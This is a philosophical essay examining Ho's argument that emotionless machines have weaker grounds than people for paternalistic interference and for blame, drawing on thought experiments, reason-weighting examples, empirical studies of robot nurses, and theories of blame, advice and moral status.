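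The phrase "in the same circumstances" has to cover differences in agents' relationships and abilities. A father has a reason to save his drowning daughter that a passing machine lacks, but this is no objection to the thesis, because a passing man lacks it too. The fact that some agents can swim and others cannot is no objection either. Ho calls such differences situation-specific and looks for a difference that holds between people and machines generally. A defender of the thesis could answer that participating in interpersonal relationships is just another circumstance. But then a person and a machine would never be in the same circumstances, and the thesis would be true but useless, because nobody could infer from it that a machine may do what a person may do.

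### The argument in steps

One can set out Ho's argument as follows:

1. The machines in question can behave as well as a good person, but they are not persons and have no feelings, consciousness or sense of self.
2. People are by default participants in interpersonal relationships, and this gives each of them a pro tanto reason to interfere with others for their good.
3. A being without reactive attitudes is not a participant by default.
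4. So these machines lack the human-relative reason by default.
5. Otherwise, a person and a machine in the same circumstances have the same reasons for and against a paternalistic act.
6. So the person has a stronger case for interfering than the machine does.
7. In some cases, the human-relative reason tips the balance.
8. So a person may sometimes interfere where a machine in the same circumstances may not.

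Step 1 is a stipulation, which protects the argument from objections about machine minds. Someone might object that a machine that behaves exactly like a caring person must really care. Ho answers that such a machine would be a person, so the argument would not apply to it. The argument therefore leaves open whether it applies to any particular machine. Ho also thinks it would be unwise to build machines that are persons, because they ought to have human rights and people could not use them merely as tools.

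Step 2 claims more than the example of Jane's fall on the stairs can support. Even if one grants step 2, step 5 is open to doubt. It requires the person and the machine to be equal in every other respect, including the reasons against interfering. If a person's interference is insulting in a way that a machine's is not, they are not equal, and the human-relative reason may not be enough to make the person's interference easier to justify.

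Step 6 is the weak conclusion, that a person is the more fitting agent. Suppose a hospital could send either a nurse or a machine to stop a patient from pulling out his drip, and either would be justified in stopping him. The weak conclusion favours sending the nurse, but it does not imply that a machine alone with the patient should stand back. The strong conclusion, in step 8, implies that it sometimes should. If reasons can differ in weight by very small amounts, the strong conclusion follows from the weak one, because there will be some case in which a person's reasons are just strong enough to justify interfering and a machine's are not. How much this matters depends on how common such cases are.

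In an earlier talk, *Don't Save Me, Let Me Die!*, Ho made the blunter claim that it is "morally wrong and psychologically unacceptable for robots to interfere with our ...". The argument about human-relative reasons cannot establish this. A machine that lacks one reason to interfere does not therefore have a reason against it, and its other reasons may be enough to justify interfering. The later paper assumes that interference by machines is justifiable in some circumstances.

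### Tom and Spooner

Ho's main case takes place in a future society where machines without personhood are everywhere. Tom (not the Tom of van Oosterum's example) is seriously ill and in great pain, and has decided to end his life. The machines, which are faster and stronger than Tom, stop him although he tells them that he is determined to die. In another version, a passerby called Rachel tries to talk him out of it and, when he does not waver, stops him. Ho supposes that Rachel and the machines are all justified, but still finds it less awful for Rachel to infringe Tom's autonomy than for the machines to do so.

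Many readers will probably agree, but the two versions differ in more than who acts. Rachel talks to Tom first, and she is only one passer-by, so Tom could try again the next day. The machines would stop him every time for the rest of his life. It would be fairer to compare Rachel with a single passing machine that pleads with Tom and then stops him once. One could also replace the machines with human wardens on every street who never let anyone die. The wardens seem worse than the single machine. So at least part of what is awful in the original case is that Tom can never escape, and that loss of autonomy would be just as great if people caused it.

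The other case comes from the film *I, Robot* (2004). After a car accident, Detective Del Spooner and a girl called Sarah are drowning, and a passing robot can save only one of them. Spooner repeatedly tells it to save Sarah. It saves him instead because it calculates that he has a 45% chance of survival and she has 11%. Spooner distrusts robots from then on. He thinks an 11% chance was enough and that a human would have known that.

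This case is a seriously flawed test of the equivalence thesis, which concerns a person and a machine that do the same thing. Spooner complains that the robot did something a good person would not have done, so by his standards it would fail the Moral Turing Test. It is also doubtful that the rescue was paternalistic. A defence of the robot's choice would appeal to the better odds of saving a life, without giving special weight to Spooner's own good, and would have supported saving Sarah if her odds had been higher.

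Ho considers what would have happened if a human rescuer had made the same choice. Spooner could have blamed her for not listening to him. She might have apologised and said she meant no disrespect, and he might have forgiven her. None of this is possible with the robot, which makes his frustration worse. But Ho accepts that the robot's act was permissible, and cites philosophers who think people can deserve blame even for permissible acts. So Spooner's case suggests at most that a human rescuer would have been preferable, which does not support the strong conclusion.

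### Empty resentment

Ho explains both cases by what the victims can feel afterwards. Tom can resent Rachel because he can see her act as disrespectful. The machine has no will, so his resentment of it has no proper object and is pointless. Expressing resentment can release anger and frustration, which Ho calls the therapeutic function of emotion. Tom loses that release once he realises that his anger at the machine is pointless.

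This argument differs from the one about human-relative reasons. A human-relative reason favours Rachel's interfering, while Tom's frustration would count against the machine's interfering. As Ho describes it, the frustration is also a harm to Tom's welfare that he suffers after the event. It varies from person to person, and someone who can get over things by shouting at a machine might not suffer it at all.

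Suppose that Tom faints as something pulls him back and never learns whether it was Rachel or a machine. His feelings afterwards are the same in either case, so any objection to the machine based on empty resentment no longer applies, but Rachel's human-relative reason is unaffected. The preference for Rachel seems much weaker in this version, though perhaps not absent, which suggests that much of the original intuition was probably about the aftermath rather than the act.

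Tom can still have someone to resent even when he knows that a machine stopped him. Ho says that Tom ought to direct his resentment at the people who deployed the machine. Anger at people he has never met is not pointless, though it may be harder to feel.

A more promising version of the argument is about answerability. Rachel will have to face Tom. He can ask her why she did it, and she can listen and perhaps admit that she was wrong. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious man and comes back to explain herself treats him better than one who avoids him, even if both were right to operate. This is a reason to have somebody answer for an interference, but that person need not be the one who interfered. Interference by a machine might therefore meet the requirement if someone spoke to Tom soon afterwards.

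It is also odd to count it against the machine that resentment towards it has no proper object. When a man learns that the person who trod on his hand had been pushed, his resentment loses its object too. He concludes that this person did not wrong him, not that the accident was worse than a deliberate act. Similarly, if nothing in the machine is a proper object of Tom's resentment, the natural inference is that the machine has not shown him disrespect.

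### Interference without an opinion

That inference leads to the best argument for the reverse of Ho's view. If paternalism is wrong because it insults people, as Shiffrin and Quong hold, a machine with no opinion of anyone's judgement may wrong them less. Suppose a woman with diabetes orders a second dessert, knowing what it will do to her. Her sister, who thinks she has no willpower, cancels the order. In another version, the restaurant's software cancels it under a rule that applies to every customer who has registered as diabetic. She loses the dessert either way, but she could reasonably mind the software less, because only her sister has passed judgement on her.

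Tsai's comparison of governments with relatives supports this. An official who announces that Americans should save more money does not offend any particular American, but a partner or in-law who tells someone the same thing may well offend them. Tsai thinks this is partly because the relative singles out one person. Software that applies one rule to everybody resembles the official. Software that has recorded her past lapses and acts on a prediction that she will give in again is more like the sister, even though it has no opinion of her.

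Enoch and Groll, who think the motive is what makes interference wrong, might reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Unlike the sister, who overrides a refusal out of concern, the software has no motive.

A defender of Ho could reply that a being with no opinion of people has no respect for them either. People may feel like livestock at an automatic gate when a machine steers them away from the dessert counter. Ho similarly reads Spooner's distrust as a refusal to accept that robots are qualified to have a say over his life. The reply has some force, but the humiliation comes from being put under a machine's control, and people made that arrangement. Similarly, in Tsai's example, a rule against spending food aid on unhealthy food expresses a condescending view of recipients no matter which cashier enforces it. The reversal is therefore strongest where the rule is general and nobody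 adopted it out of contempt.

Software can also make people feel belittled. *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* reports an online experiment with fictional scenarios in which unrequested help from AI lowered users' sense of their own competence more than requested help did. The effect was larger among people who knew more about AI. But the experiment compared two kinds of help from AI, so it does not show whether the same help from a colleague would have hurt more. Tsai also points out that feeling insulted is different from being treated insultingly.

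### How much difference the extra reason makes

An example with invented weights illustrates the strong conclusion. Suppose that welfare counts 6 in favour of interfering, the human-relative reason counts 2 in favour, and autonomy counts 7 against. An agent may interfere only if the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against. A person may interfere because the reasons in favour total 8, but a machine may not, because it lacks the human-relative reason and its total is only 6.

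Now let the weight of autonomy vary, and add a machine whose greater competence counts for a further 3:

| Weight of autonomy | Person (6 + 2 = 8) | Machine (6) | More competent machine (6 + 3 = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | may interfere | may interfere | may interfere |
| 7 | may interfere | may not | may interfere |
| 9 | may not | may not | may not |

The person and the ordinary machine get different verdicts only when autonomy weighs at least 6 and less than 8. In general, if *W* is the weight of welfare, *H* that of the human-relative reason and *A* that of autonomy, the verdicts differ only when *W* ≤ *A* < *W* + *H*. This range has width *H*, so if autonomy were equally likely to weigh anything from 0 to 20, a human-relative reason of weight 2 would change the verdict in one case out of ten. It would do so less often if a refusal weakens the reason, as Jane's refusal of help on the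 stairs seemed to.

A machine's greater competence can reverse the order. If autonomy weighs 8.5, the competent machine may interfere but the human may not. Ho accepts that competence, or danger to a human rescuer, can outweigh the human-relative reason, but replies that only some machines have these advantages, and only in some situations. This reply is enough to defend the claim that the equivalence thesis is false. It gives less support to the practical claim that people should usually do the interfering, since designers tend to build machines for tasks that machines do well.

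It is also unclear whether the human-relative reason should be a fixed amount. When a life is at stake, as in Tom's case, welfare might count 60 and autonomy 70, and a fixed 2 would be negligible. The reason could instead grow with the stakes, because goodwill requires more when someone is in greater danger. We could model this by treating being human as one of van Oosterum's modifiers, which here would raise the weight of welfare by a third. This turns 6 into 8 and 60 into 80, so Rachel may stop Tom and the machine may not. It also sensibly gives a person no extra reason to interfere when interfering would do no good. But on this model people would have no separate human-relative reason, only a stronger version of a reason that machines have too.

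Machines that weigh such considerations already exist in a simple form. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to respond to patients who refuse their medicine. According to AZoRobotics, it balances the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy. It backs off if the drug is only a painkiller, but if the drug is essential, it may insist or report the refusal to a human overseer. Ho's argument implies that designers could make such a machine act wrongly by having it copy good nurses. Suppose the designers ask nurses when they would insist, and set the machine to do the same. With the weights above, nurses would rightly insist whenever autonomy weighed less than 8. The machine would also insist in those cases, but it would act wrongly whenever autonomy weighed between 6 and 8.

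The result changes if a competent refusal excludes welfare from consideration. If autonomy weighs 7, the person has only the human-relative reason, which weighs 2, and the machine has no reason to interfere, so neither may do so. The human-relative reason could decide a case only if autonomy weighed less than 2, as when a stranger brushes the snow off a man's coat after he has said not to bother. Even that case disappears if the refusal also excludes the human-relative reason, or if being human only modifies the weight of welfare. Welfare still counts when a choice is not voluntary enough, but autonomy then usually counts for little, so both the person and the machine may interfere. Someone who accepts exclusion can therefore agree with Ho about the reasons and still find almost no case in which a person may interfere and a machine may not.

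The possibility of insult changes the calculation again. Suppose that the 7 against the person consists of 4 for the loss of control and 3 for the insult. The machine takes away the same control without the insult, so it has 6 against 4, while the person has 8 against 7. Both may interfere, but the machine has the better case, with a net score of 2 compared with the person's 1. Which of them has the better case depends on whether a person's goodwill adds more than a person's low opinion takes away. Ho's argument doesn't fix these amounts, and they probably differ between a frightened stranger on a bridge and a relative who has been finding fault for years.

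### How people judge interference by machines

Ho's verdicts on Tom and Spooner are intuitions. The most direct evidence on whether other people share them comes from Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023). They began by interviewing 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine Finnish homes for the elderly. Each resident heard a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates an unwilling patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many were so concerned about the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. The interviewer also asked how they would feel if the nurse were human. Some thought it would be worse, because a human nurse would know what she was doing and so would violate the patient's autonomy deliberately, which is close to the insult argument. Others preferred a human nurse because a patient could ask her for an explanation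 or for empathy, which is closer to Ho's view.

Laakasuo and colleagues then ran four experiments using a similar story, set in 2035. A doctor orders a nurse to make sure that a patient takes medicine that would help but is not strictly necessary. The patient refuses it. The nurse, who is a human or a robot, either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was necessary, morally right or inhumane. Among 135 visitors to a public library, the human nurse who used force scored about one point higher than the robot that did the same. When the nurse respected the refusal, the scores for human and robot did not differ significantly.

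The other experiments tested possible explanations. One was that people assume robots are clumsy, so the researchers told 981 online participants that the nurse was either highly competent or prone to mistakes. The robot that used force still scored lower than the human, by about 0.6 points when the nurse was described as competent and 0.7 when described as prone to mistakes. In an experiment with 268 library visitors, the patient was either unchanged or dead the next day, with no suggestion that the nurse had caused the death. The gap was again between half a point and three-quarters of a point. It also appeared among 500 online participants, some of whom read that the doctor who gave the order was an AI.

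These results fit Ho's weak conclusion. People judged the same act of force more harshly when a machine carried it out, and neither incompetence nor a bad outcome explains why. The difference cannot be due only to items such as "inhumane", which may come more readily to mind for a robot, because the robot did not score lower when it left the patient alone. However, the story differs somewhat from the case Ho has in mind, because the nurse acts on a doctor's order. A lower average score also does not mean that people accepted the strong conclusion, that the human nurse's act was permissible and the robot's was not.

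A later study by Patrícia Arriaga and colleagues did not find the same gap. They gave 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, a version of the story without the physical force. The nurse explains the health benefits of the medicine or the harm of refusing it, and then either respects the patient's decision or tells her she will have to take it. Participants preferred the nurse who respected the decision, by 5.16 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale. Whether the nurse was human or a robot made no significant difference, although participants held the human more responsible, by 4.44 to 3.30.

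The two studies differ in several ways, so the absence of force may not explain the different results. If it does, the results are a problem for Ho. Human-relative reasons most strongly support interference by a person when that person is expressing concern, as Charlie does when he offers Jane help a second time. We would therefore expect people to prefer the human nurse when she urges the patient to take her medicine, but Arriaga and colleagues found no difference in that case. A special dislike of physical force by machines would fit the results better. People may fear being unable to plead with a machine or stop it once it has hold of them.

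Nor do people always judge machines more severely. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes research in which people judged human agents more wrong and more blameworthy than AI agents for the same harmful act. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* uses the term "asymmetry effect" for the uneven pattern in which people object only to certain decisions by machines. In one of its examples, which resembles Spooner's case, two drunk people have caused an emergency at sea, and a rescuer must choose between saving them and saving one innocent victim. People think badly of a robot that saves the two, but they do not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for either choice. They seem to allow human rescuers a discretion that they deny to robots. This is a difference in what each may do, as Ho's strong conclusion requires, but it has no obvious connection to paternalism or to anyone's resentment.

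In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 participants in a field study about AI assistants that took different levels of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, a term that here seems to describe how far the assistant goes rather than how voluntary the user's choice is. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, though participants did not always think such actions reduced their own autonomy. In a related study of 272 participants, *From Whether to How Much* (2025), Mihale-Wilson found that people most often chose to delegate a task partially.

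People resisted fully autonomous action even where they saw no threat to their autonomy. They may have objected to who was acting, as Ho would expect. They may also have worried about mistakes, or may have lost control without noticing it, a danger that *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* raises. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not measure how people would feel about a human assistant who acted just as autonomously.

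Findings like these cannot directly establish what reasons there are. Even if most people in a survey objected to a female surgeon, she would have no less reason to operate. But Ho cannot dismiss surveys as easily as most philosophers can, because the cases of Tom and Spooner rely on readers sharing a reaction, and the theory behind them holds that people's shared attitudes partly determine what counts as a reason. If attitudes to machines varied widely between countries, or faded as people got used to machines, a defender of that theory would have to explain why the reasons did not change too.

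The nursing experiments are also limited because each participant read about either a human or a robot and never compared the two. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if they had to choose explicitly between alternatives. Someone who gave the robot a low score might decide that both nurses deserve the same score after reading the two stories side by side.

A better test of Ho's explanation would vary whether the machine can care about the patient. If interference by machines is harder to justify because they lack reactive attitudes, people should object less to a machine they believe has feelings. Laakasuo and colleagues did not vary this, and the earlier research they cite has mixed results. Young and Monroe found that people were more tolerant of moral decisions by machines that seemed to have humanlike minds, though still less tolerant than of human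 decisions. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, however, making a medical computer seem to have more of a mind apparently made people less willing to let it decide.

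## Blame, advice and the complaint of meddling

Lacking a human-relative reason to interfere does not give machines a reason to hold back. Ho's second argument against the equivalence thesis, which concerns blame, would give them one. According to Ho, a machine that blames a person always meddles, meaning it involves itself in something that is not its business.

### Blame as a change in a relationship

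Ho relies on the account of blame in T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008). For Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that their conduct shows an attitude that impairs one's relationship with them, and to adjust the relationship accordingly. An attitude impairs a relationship if it violates that relationship's standards. *Salience, Imagination, and Moral Luck* (2017) gives the example of a woman who betrays a friend's trust. The friend might stop confiding in her and avoid conversations that would expose his weaknesses. He could do both without feeling angry or saying anything to her, which is why critics such as Susan Wolf think Scanlon leaves out something essential to blame.

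The account seems to make it impossible to blame a stranger. Scanlon answers that all moral agents stand in a "moral relationship" with one another because they can all respond to reasons. Its standards include not harming people or lying to them, helping them when this is easy, and being disposed to feel pleased when things go well for them. A mugger violates these standards, so his victim can blame him even if they had never met.

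On this view, how much a wrong matters depends on who is blaming. Two drivers are equally reckless, but one gets home safely while the other kills a child who runs into the road. Their attitudes are the same, yet the child's parents have far more to reconsider in their relationship with the second driver. The idea that blame varies with the blamer also has appeal outside Scanlon's theory. Köglsperger (2026), in *Fitting Blame and the Partiality Problem*, points out that this idea conflicts with the common definition of blameworthiness, on which it is fitting for everyone to blame a wrongdoer to the same degree.

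Scanlon's account suggests a simple explanation of why blame can be meddling. If blame is a response to damage in one's own relationship with the wrongdoer, someone whose relationship with him is undamaged has nothing to respond to. If she blames him anyway, she treats other people's trouble as her own.

### Kate and the robot

In Ho's example, Will and his wife, Lizzy, are arguing heatedly in a shopping mall about whether to buy a luxury item. Kate overhears them as she passes and tells Will that he should listen to his wife. He replies that it is none of her business. Ho thinks he is right, because the argument has not impaired the couple's relationship with Kate. In a second version, the couple argue so loudly that Kate blames them for the noise. Her blame could be appropriate here, since shouting is disrespectful to the people around them, including her.

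Ho then replaces Kate with a robot, out shopping for its owner, that tells the couple not to argue so loudly. The robot is not a person, so the shouting does not disrespect it, and it has no interpersonal relationship with the couple that the shouting could impair. The robot is therefore meddling when it blames them, although Kate was not. This reasoning does not depend on what the couple have done, so Ho concludes that there is always a pro tanto reason against using robots to blame people.

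This conclusion does not quite follow from Scanlon's definition. If blaming someone means revising one's relationship with them, a robot that has no relationships cannot blame anyone, appropriately or otherwise. Fritz and Miller, in *A Standing Asymmetry Between Blame and Forgiveness*, hold that a person can blame someone without having the standing to do so, that is, when it is not her place. Kate's remark about the purchase is an example. On Scanlon's definition, the robot is more like a parrot that has learned to say "shame on you", which we would not accuse of meddling. Ho could reply that reproachful words from a machine are unwelcome whether or not they amount to blame. That may be so, but this objection is about how the words affect people, and a machine could avoid it by speaking politely.

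Ho's combination of Strawson and Scanlon causes another difficulty. As *Personal relationships and blame* reports, Scanlon finds accounts based on reactive attitudes "too thin", because they cannot explain changes such as being less ready to deal with the wrongdoer. Yet a machine can make such changes. A library's software might stop reserving books for a member who keeps damaging them, without resenting him. Ho can insist that the software has no relationship with the member to revise. But Scanlon bases the moral relationship on the ability to respond to reasons, so Ho needs to show that machines lack this ability, which does not follow from their lack of feelings.

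### Too much meddling

Ho admits that many people have no interpersonal relationship with Will and Lizzy and would be meddling if they blamed them. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about human-relative reasons, in which strangers are participants in interpersonal relationships by default. If Charlie has such a relationship with Jane when he finds her on the stairs, Kate has one with Will. Ho says the crucial difference is that people *can* establish genuine relationships with the couple and robots cannot. But even if Kate might become Will's closest friend next year, her remark about the purchase would still be meddling today.

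Suppose Will is humiliating Lizzy in front of the other shoppers. *Standing to Epistemically Blame* describes a common "business condition", which allows someone to blame a wrongdoer only if the wrong in some sense harms or affects her or others close to her. Read strictly, this condition would require Kate to say nothing, because Lizzy is a stranger to her, and would prevent most people from blaming a murderer in another city. Scanlon's moral relationship avoids this result, since a man who humiliates his wife shows a disregard for persons that concerns everyone. But if Will is only slightly unfair to Lizzy about the purchase, he also shows some disregard for a person, so Kate could blame him for that after all. An account based on relationships therefore counts either too much blame as meddling or too little, unless something besides relationships separates the two cases.

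*Salience, Imagination, and Moral Luck* describes a case that also counts against making blame depend so heavily on relationships. Sarah is pregnant by one of two men. Each man believes he is the father and leaves town. When her child grows up and learns what happened, he blames both men deeply. He seems entitled to blame them equally, because they showed the same disregard for him, even though only one of them is his father. If the other man is just as much to blame, the lack of a particular relationship matters less to blame than Ho's argument requires.

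Snedegar (2024), in *Meddlesome Blame and Negotiating Standing*, offers a better explanation of why Kate should keep out of the purchase. Couples need some privacy to work out what they expect of each other and how to deal with failures, and outside criticism can take that away. The person wronged also has a special claim to respond first. If Lizzy wants to confront Will herself, a bystander who steps in may divert the apology he owes her. Neither consideration protects a man who abuses his wife from outside criticism, and Snedegar accepts that some wrongs are everyone's business.

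On this explanation, Kate and the robot are in the same position. Either would intrude by commenting on the purchase but not by objecting to the noise, because a couple who shout in a mall have no claim to privacy about how loud they are.

Snedegar also thinks the boundary is often not settled in advance. Telling someone to mind their own business can draw a new boundary rather than point out an old one. If one parent gets drunk and leaves the other to look after a restless newborn all night, the couple may decide whether their friends can criticise him for it. Presumably they could also let a machine do so. Will and Lizzy might want a budgeting program to tell them when they have spent foolishly because they do not want to hear it from Kate. Its criticism would then not be meddling, so Ho's "always" is too strong.

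### Reports and messages

The robot in the mall could do much of what people would want from it without blaming anyone. It could tell Will and Lizzy that people at the far end of the hall can hear them, which is what the couple need to know. Snedegar notes that blame pressures a wrongdoer to explain himself or express remorse to the person blaming him. Nobody owes a shopping robot remorse, so the robot loses nothing by informing the couple without applying that pressure.

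A machine can still meddle when it states only facts. Suppose a smart speaker in Will and Lizzy's kitchen remarks after a quarrel that Will interrupted Lizzy eleven times. The count may be accurate, and Will may have no complaint about how the speaker got the information, since he bought the device and left it on. He could still object that it should not have mentioned the interruptions. Snedegar makes the same point about people, who may learn of a wrong innocently and still have no business bringing it up.

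A machine could also speak for the people disturbed. Snedegar says that blaming someone on a victim's behalf typically requires the victim's consent. Ho's robot lacks that consent, because its owner is elsewhere and none of the shoppers has asked it to speak. But suppose a woman with a sleeping baby asks a robot that works in the mall to tell the couple to lower their voices. The complaint is hers, and Will can apologise to her. The robot needs no relationship with Will to pass on her complaint, just as a postman needs none with the recipient to deliver an angry letter.

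It is more doubtful whether a machine should speak for people who have not asked it to. Snedegar allows that third parties should sometimes step in, especially when a victim is unable to blame the wrongdoer, and this might apply to a machine that looks after patients who cannot speak. But the woman in the mall may prefer to put up with the noise or go over herself. A robot that complained on her behalf whenever it detected shouting would take that choice from her.

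### Unasked advice

Giving someone good reasons seems much more respectful than blaming or forcing them. Cholbi notes that Mill ruled out compulsion but allowed people to reason with others and try to persuade them. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even rational persuasion is paternalistic when the adviser acts from distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is the other person's to decide.

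Duncan (2025), in *I Thought We Were Friends!*, gives an example that tests this claim. Phelipé has studied hard for a test the next day and is thinking of going to a party with friends who have kept him out too late before. He has recently resolved to put his education first and is eager to prove himself. His friend Alex lists his past failures of self-control and argues that he will probably fail again. Alex's reasons are good, and he neither lies nor manipulates, yet something seems wrong. Duncan doubts that paternalism explains it, because Phelipé has already had a chance to think about the decision and friends discuss such things.

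Duncan's explanation relies on three features of friendship: care, vulnerability and trust. Care affects who has the standing to advise. A stranger in a restaurant may recommend the steamed clams because the place is known for them, but if her reason is your cholesterol, you could fairly ask why she cares. A close friend may mention your cholesterol, and may even be at fault for not doing so. Vulnerability means that a friend's advice can also do more harm. Phelipé gives Alex's opinion extra weight, so he is more likely to accept the implied message that he should not trust himself. Trust also influences people directly. If Alex had said he trusted Phelipé to leave early, that might have helped Phelipé to do it.

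Suppose the advice comes from a study-planning program, which sends Phelipé the same list of failures as he puts on his coat. By Tsai's conditions, this is paternalistic only if the designers' distrust counts, because the program itself distrusts nobody. But the message can convey distrust and intrude just as much as Alex's did. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* replies to Tsai that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, a program that keeps arguing after Phelipé tells it to stop wrongs him for the same reason Alex would.

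The timing of advice may also matter. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemic paternalism, which roughly means interfering in someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs. A program that gives someone the answer while they are still working it out interferes in this way, even if the answer is correct. People can ask a friend to let them think, but programs can interrupt far more often than friends do.

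Duncan's account does not rule out unasked advice from machines, but it limits what they may advise about. Duncan says an adviser's standing comes from a relationship that licenses caring about the other person, not from the care alone. A tutor's concern, for instance, properly covers her pupil's academic work and little else. A machine's task could set similar limits. A restaurant's ordering screen may recommend the clams as a speciality but should not bring up cholesterol, whereas a diet program the diner installed to watch their cholesterol may. Likewise, the study planner may mention the test, but Phelipé's choice of friends is outside its task.

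People also have different reasons to listen to machines than to friends. Duncan thinks that a trusted friend's advice has weight partly because it comes from care, while a professional's expertise can give a client reason to follow her advice even if he relies on her without trusting her. A machine without feelings can offer only the second kind of reason. Pointing out something that a person has overlooked requires little trust, so this is the safest kind of advice for a machine to give, as when it tells Phelipé that the last bus leaves at ten past eleven. A tactless remark from a machine may also do less damage than one from Alex, if Phelipé cares less about what the machine seems to think of him. But a machine cannot encourage him by saying "I trust you" as Alex could, because it has no hopes for him to live up to.

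*Resentment of Advice and Norms of Advice* (2017) asks whether people should withhold advice that the recipient is likely to resent. Duncan argues that between friends, the chance to help can be worth the risk of resentment, and that someone whose friend kept quiet may later protest, "Why didn't you say something?" A person could make the same complaint about a diet program that failed to mention a dangerous ingredient, but he would mean that the program had not done its job, and he would have no grounds to feel betrayed by it.

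### Blaming without interfering, and the reverse

Standing to blame someone does not include permission to interfere with them. If Will spends the couple's holiday savings, Lizzy may blame him, but she may not lock him in the house to keep him away from the shops. Duncan similarly distinguishes advising from demanding. Alex may urge his friend Phelipé to stay at home, but their friendship does not entitle Alex to order him to. So even if a machine had standing to blame people, it would need some other justification for controlling what they do.

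A person can also be permitted to interfere without having standing to blame. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* lists the three most commonly cited conditions of standing: that the wrong is the blamer's business, that she is not a hypocrite, and that she was not complicit in it. Protecting someone does not generally require any of these. A man who often drives drunk is in no position to reproach a friend for it, but he may still take the friend's keys. A betting company that has spent months tempting a customer with free bets has little standing to reproach him through its app for gambling away his rent. It may still be right for the app to refuse his next bet, particularly if he set a limit when he was calmer.

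Ho's argument about blame cannot show that machines have a general reason not to interfere, because a machine can interfere with someone without blaming her. A car that will not start until the driver fastens her seat belt does this. If the car also displayed a message saying that a responsible mother would not need reminding, she could accuse it of meddling. The manufacturer could answer by removing the message, but the car still would not start until she fastened her seat belt.

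Interference can itself be meddling. If the robot in the mall took the luxury item out of Will's hands and put it back on the shelf, it would intrude on a decision that belongs to him and Lizzy. But Kate would intrude just as much if she did the same.

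## Whether a machine can take part in an interpersonal relationship

Ho's arguments about interference and blame apply only to machines that are not persons and have no feelings. This condition is about what a machine is, not whether people see it as a person or the law recognises it as one.

### Pets, owners and gratitude

Many people are closer to their pets than to their neighbours, although pets are not persons, so perhaps people can have much the same relationship with a machine. Ho replies that some pets, such as dogs, have emotions. A dog can be loyal, and its owner can have reason to be grateful to it because its behaviour expresses something like goodwill. The relationship is not fully interpersonal, but it comes closer than a relationship with an emotionless machine.

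This reply suggests that emotion matters more to Ho's argument than personhood. A machine might have the conduct of a good person and the emotional life of a dog. If its owner wandered towards a busy road after a bad evening, it would pull him back because it felt something like devotion. It would not be a person, but the reasoning in Ho's reply implies that it should have at least a weak version of the human-relative reason. If so, the reason comes in degrees, and machines could begin to acquire it before anyone had grounds to call them persons.

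Some owners may treat their machines as persons and mind interference from them less than interference from a stranger. Ho answers that treating something as a person does not make it one. A child who puts a coat on a teddy bear has not made the bear able to feel cold. Ho takes a similar view of trust. Mark Coeckelbergh and Herman Tavani have argued that people could trust robots by default, but people can also trust a car to last a long journey, and that does not give the car a reason to interfere with them. (An owner who chooses a relationship with a machine may also be accepting its interference, which is a separate matter.)

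Gratitude seems to create a further problem, because it is a reactive attitude and people do feel it towards machines that help them. Ho redirects it, like Tom's resentment, to the people who designed or deployed the machine, since they had someone's good in mind and the machine did not. This answer works best when the designers foresaw the help. Suppose a widower who cannot sleep tells a chatbot about his wife, and it asks a question no engineer thought of, which gets him to talk about her death for the first time. He can be grateful to the company, but more as a reader is grateful to a publisher than as he would be to a friend who sat up with him. Perhaps he owes nobody the second kind of gratitude, but that does not show that the chatbot meant him well.

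The last objection extends behaviourism from agency to the mind. If acting well is enough to make a machine a moral agent, perhaps acting kindly is enough to give it goodwill. Ho considers this view of the mind controversial and repeats that such machines would be persons, so the argument does not cover them. Ho is consistent here but concedes a lot, because if behaviourism about minds is true, anything that behaved like a good person would be a person, and nothing could fit Ho's description. Ho answers that the argument is worth considering unless critics can prove that such machines must be persons. But a weaker form of behaviourism causes trouble for Ho without proving this.

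### Judging by performance

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face. One critic compared the robot to a smartphone in a dress. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher does not defend the decision, but argues that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being with significant moral status, people ought to give it the same status, regardless of what goes on inside it. A being has moral status if there are ethical limits on how others may treat it.

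Danaher's claim is about evidence, and he allows that consciousness may be what ultimately gives a being its moral status. But nobody can observe another's consciousness, so people have to infer it from behaviour, and evidence that is good enough for a human should be good enough for a robot. If doctors told you that your spouse of twenty years was an alien made of silicon, it would be cruel to conclude that your spouse had no moral status, given those years of loving behaviour. People can fake things, but the evidence of faking is also behaviour. If a friend limps into your office and goes running the next day, the running gives you reason to doubt the limp.

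Danaher also considers a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Danaher argues that we could not know that it felt nothing, because no evidence would be strong enough to outweigh its behaviour. Ho's machines are beings of this kind. If Danaher is right, Ho could be correct about what reasons such machines would lack, but nobody would ever be justified in saying that a particular machine was one of them.

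However, Danaher's conclusion is about how people should treat robots, and having moral status does not give a being human-relative reasons. A mouse has some moral status, but it has no reason to help Jane up from the stairs. Danaher suggests that robots may soon behave like animals such as mice, if they do not already. People would then have duties to robots, but this would not make the robots participants in interpersonal relationships. To be a participant, a robot would have to behave like a being that can show regard for others.

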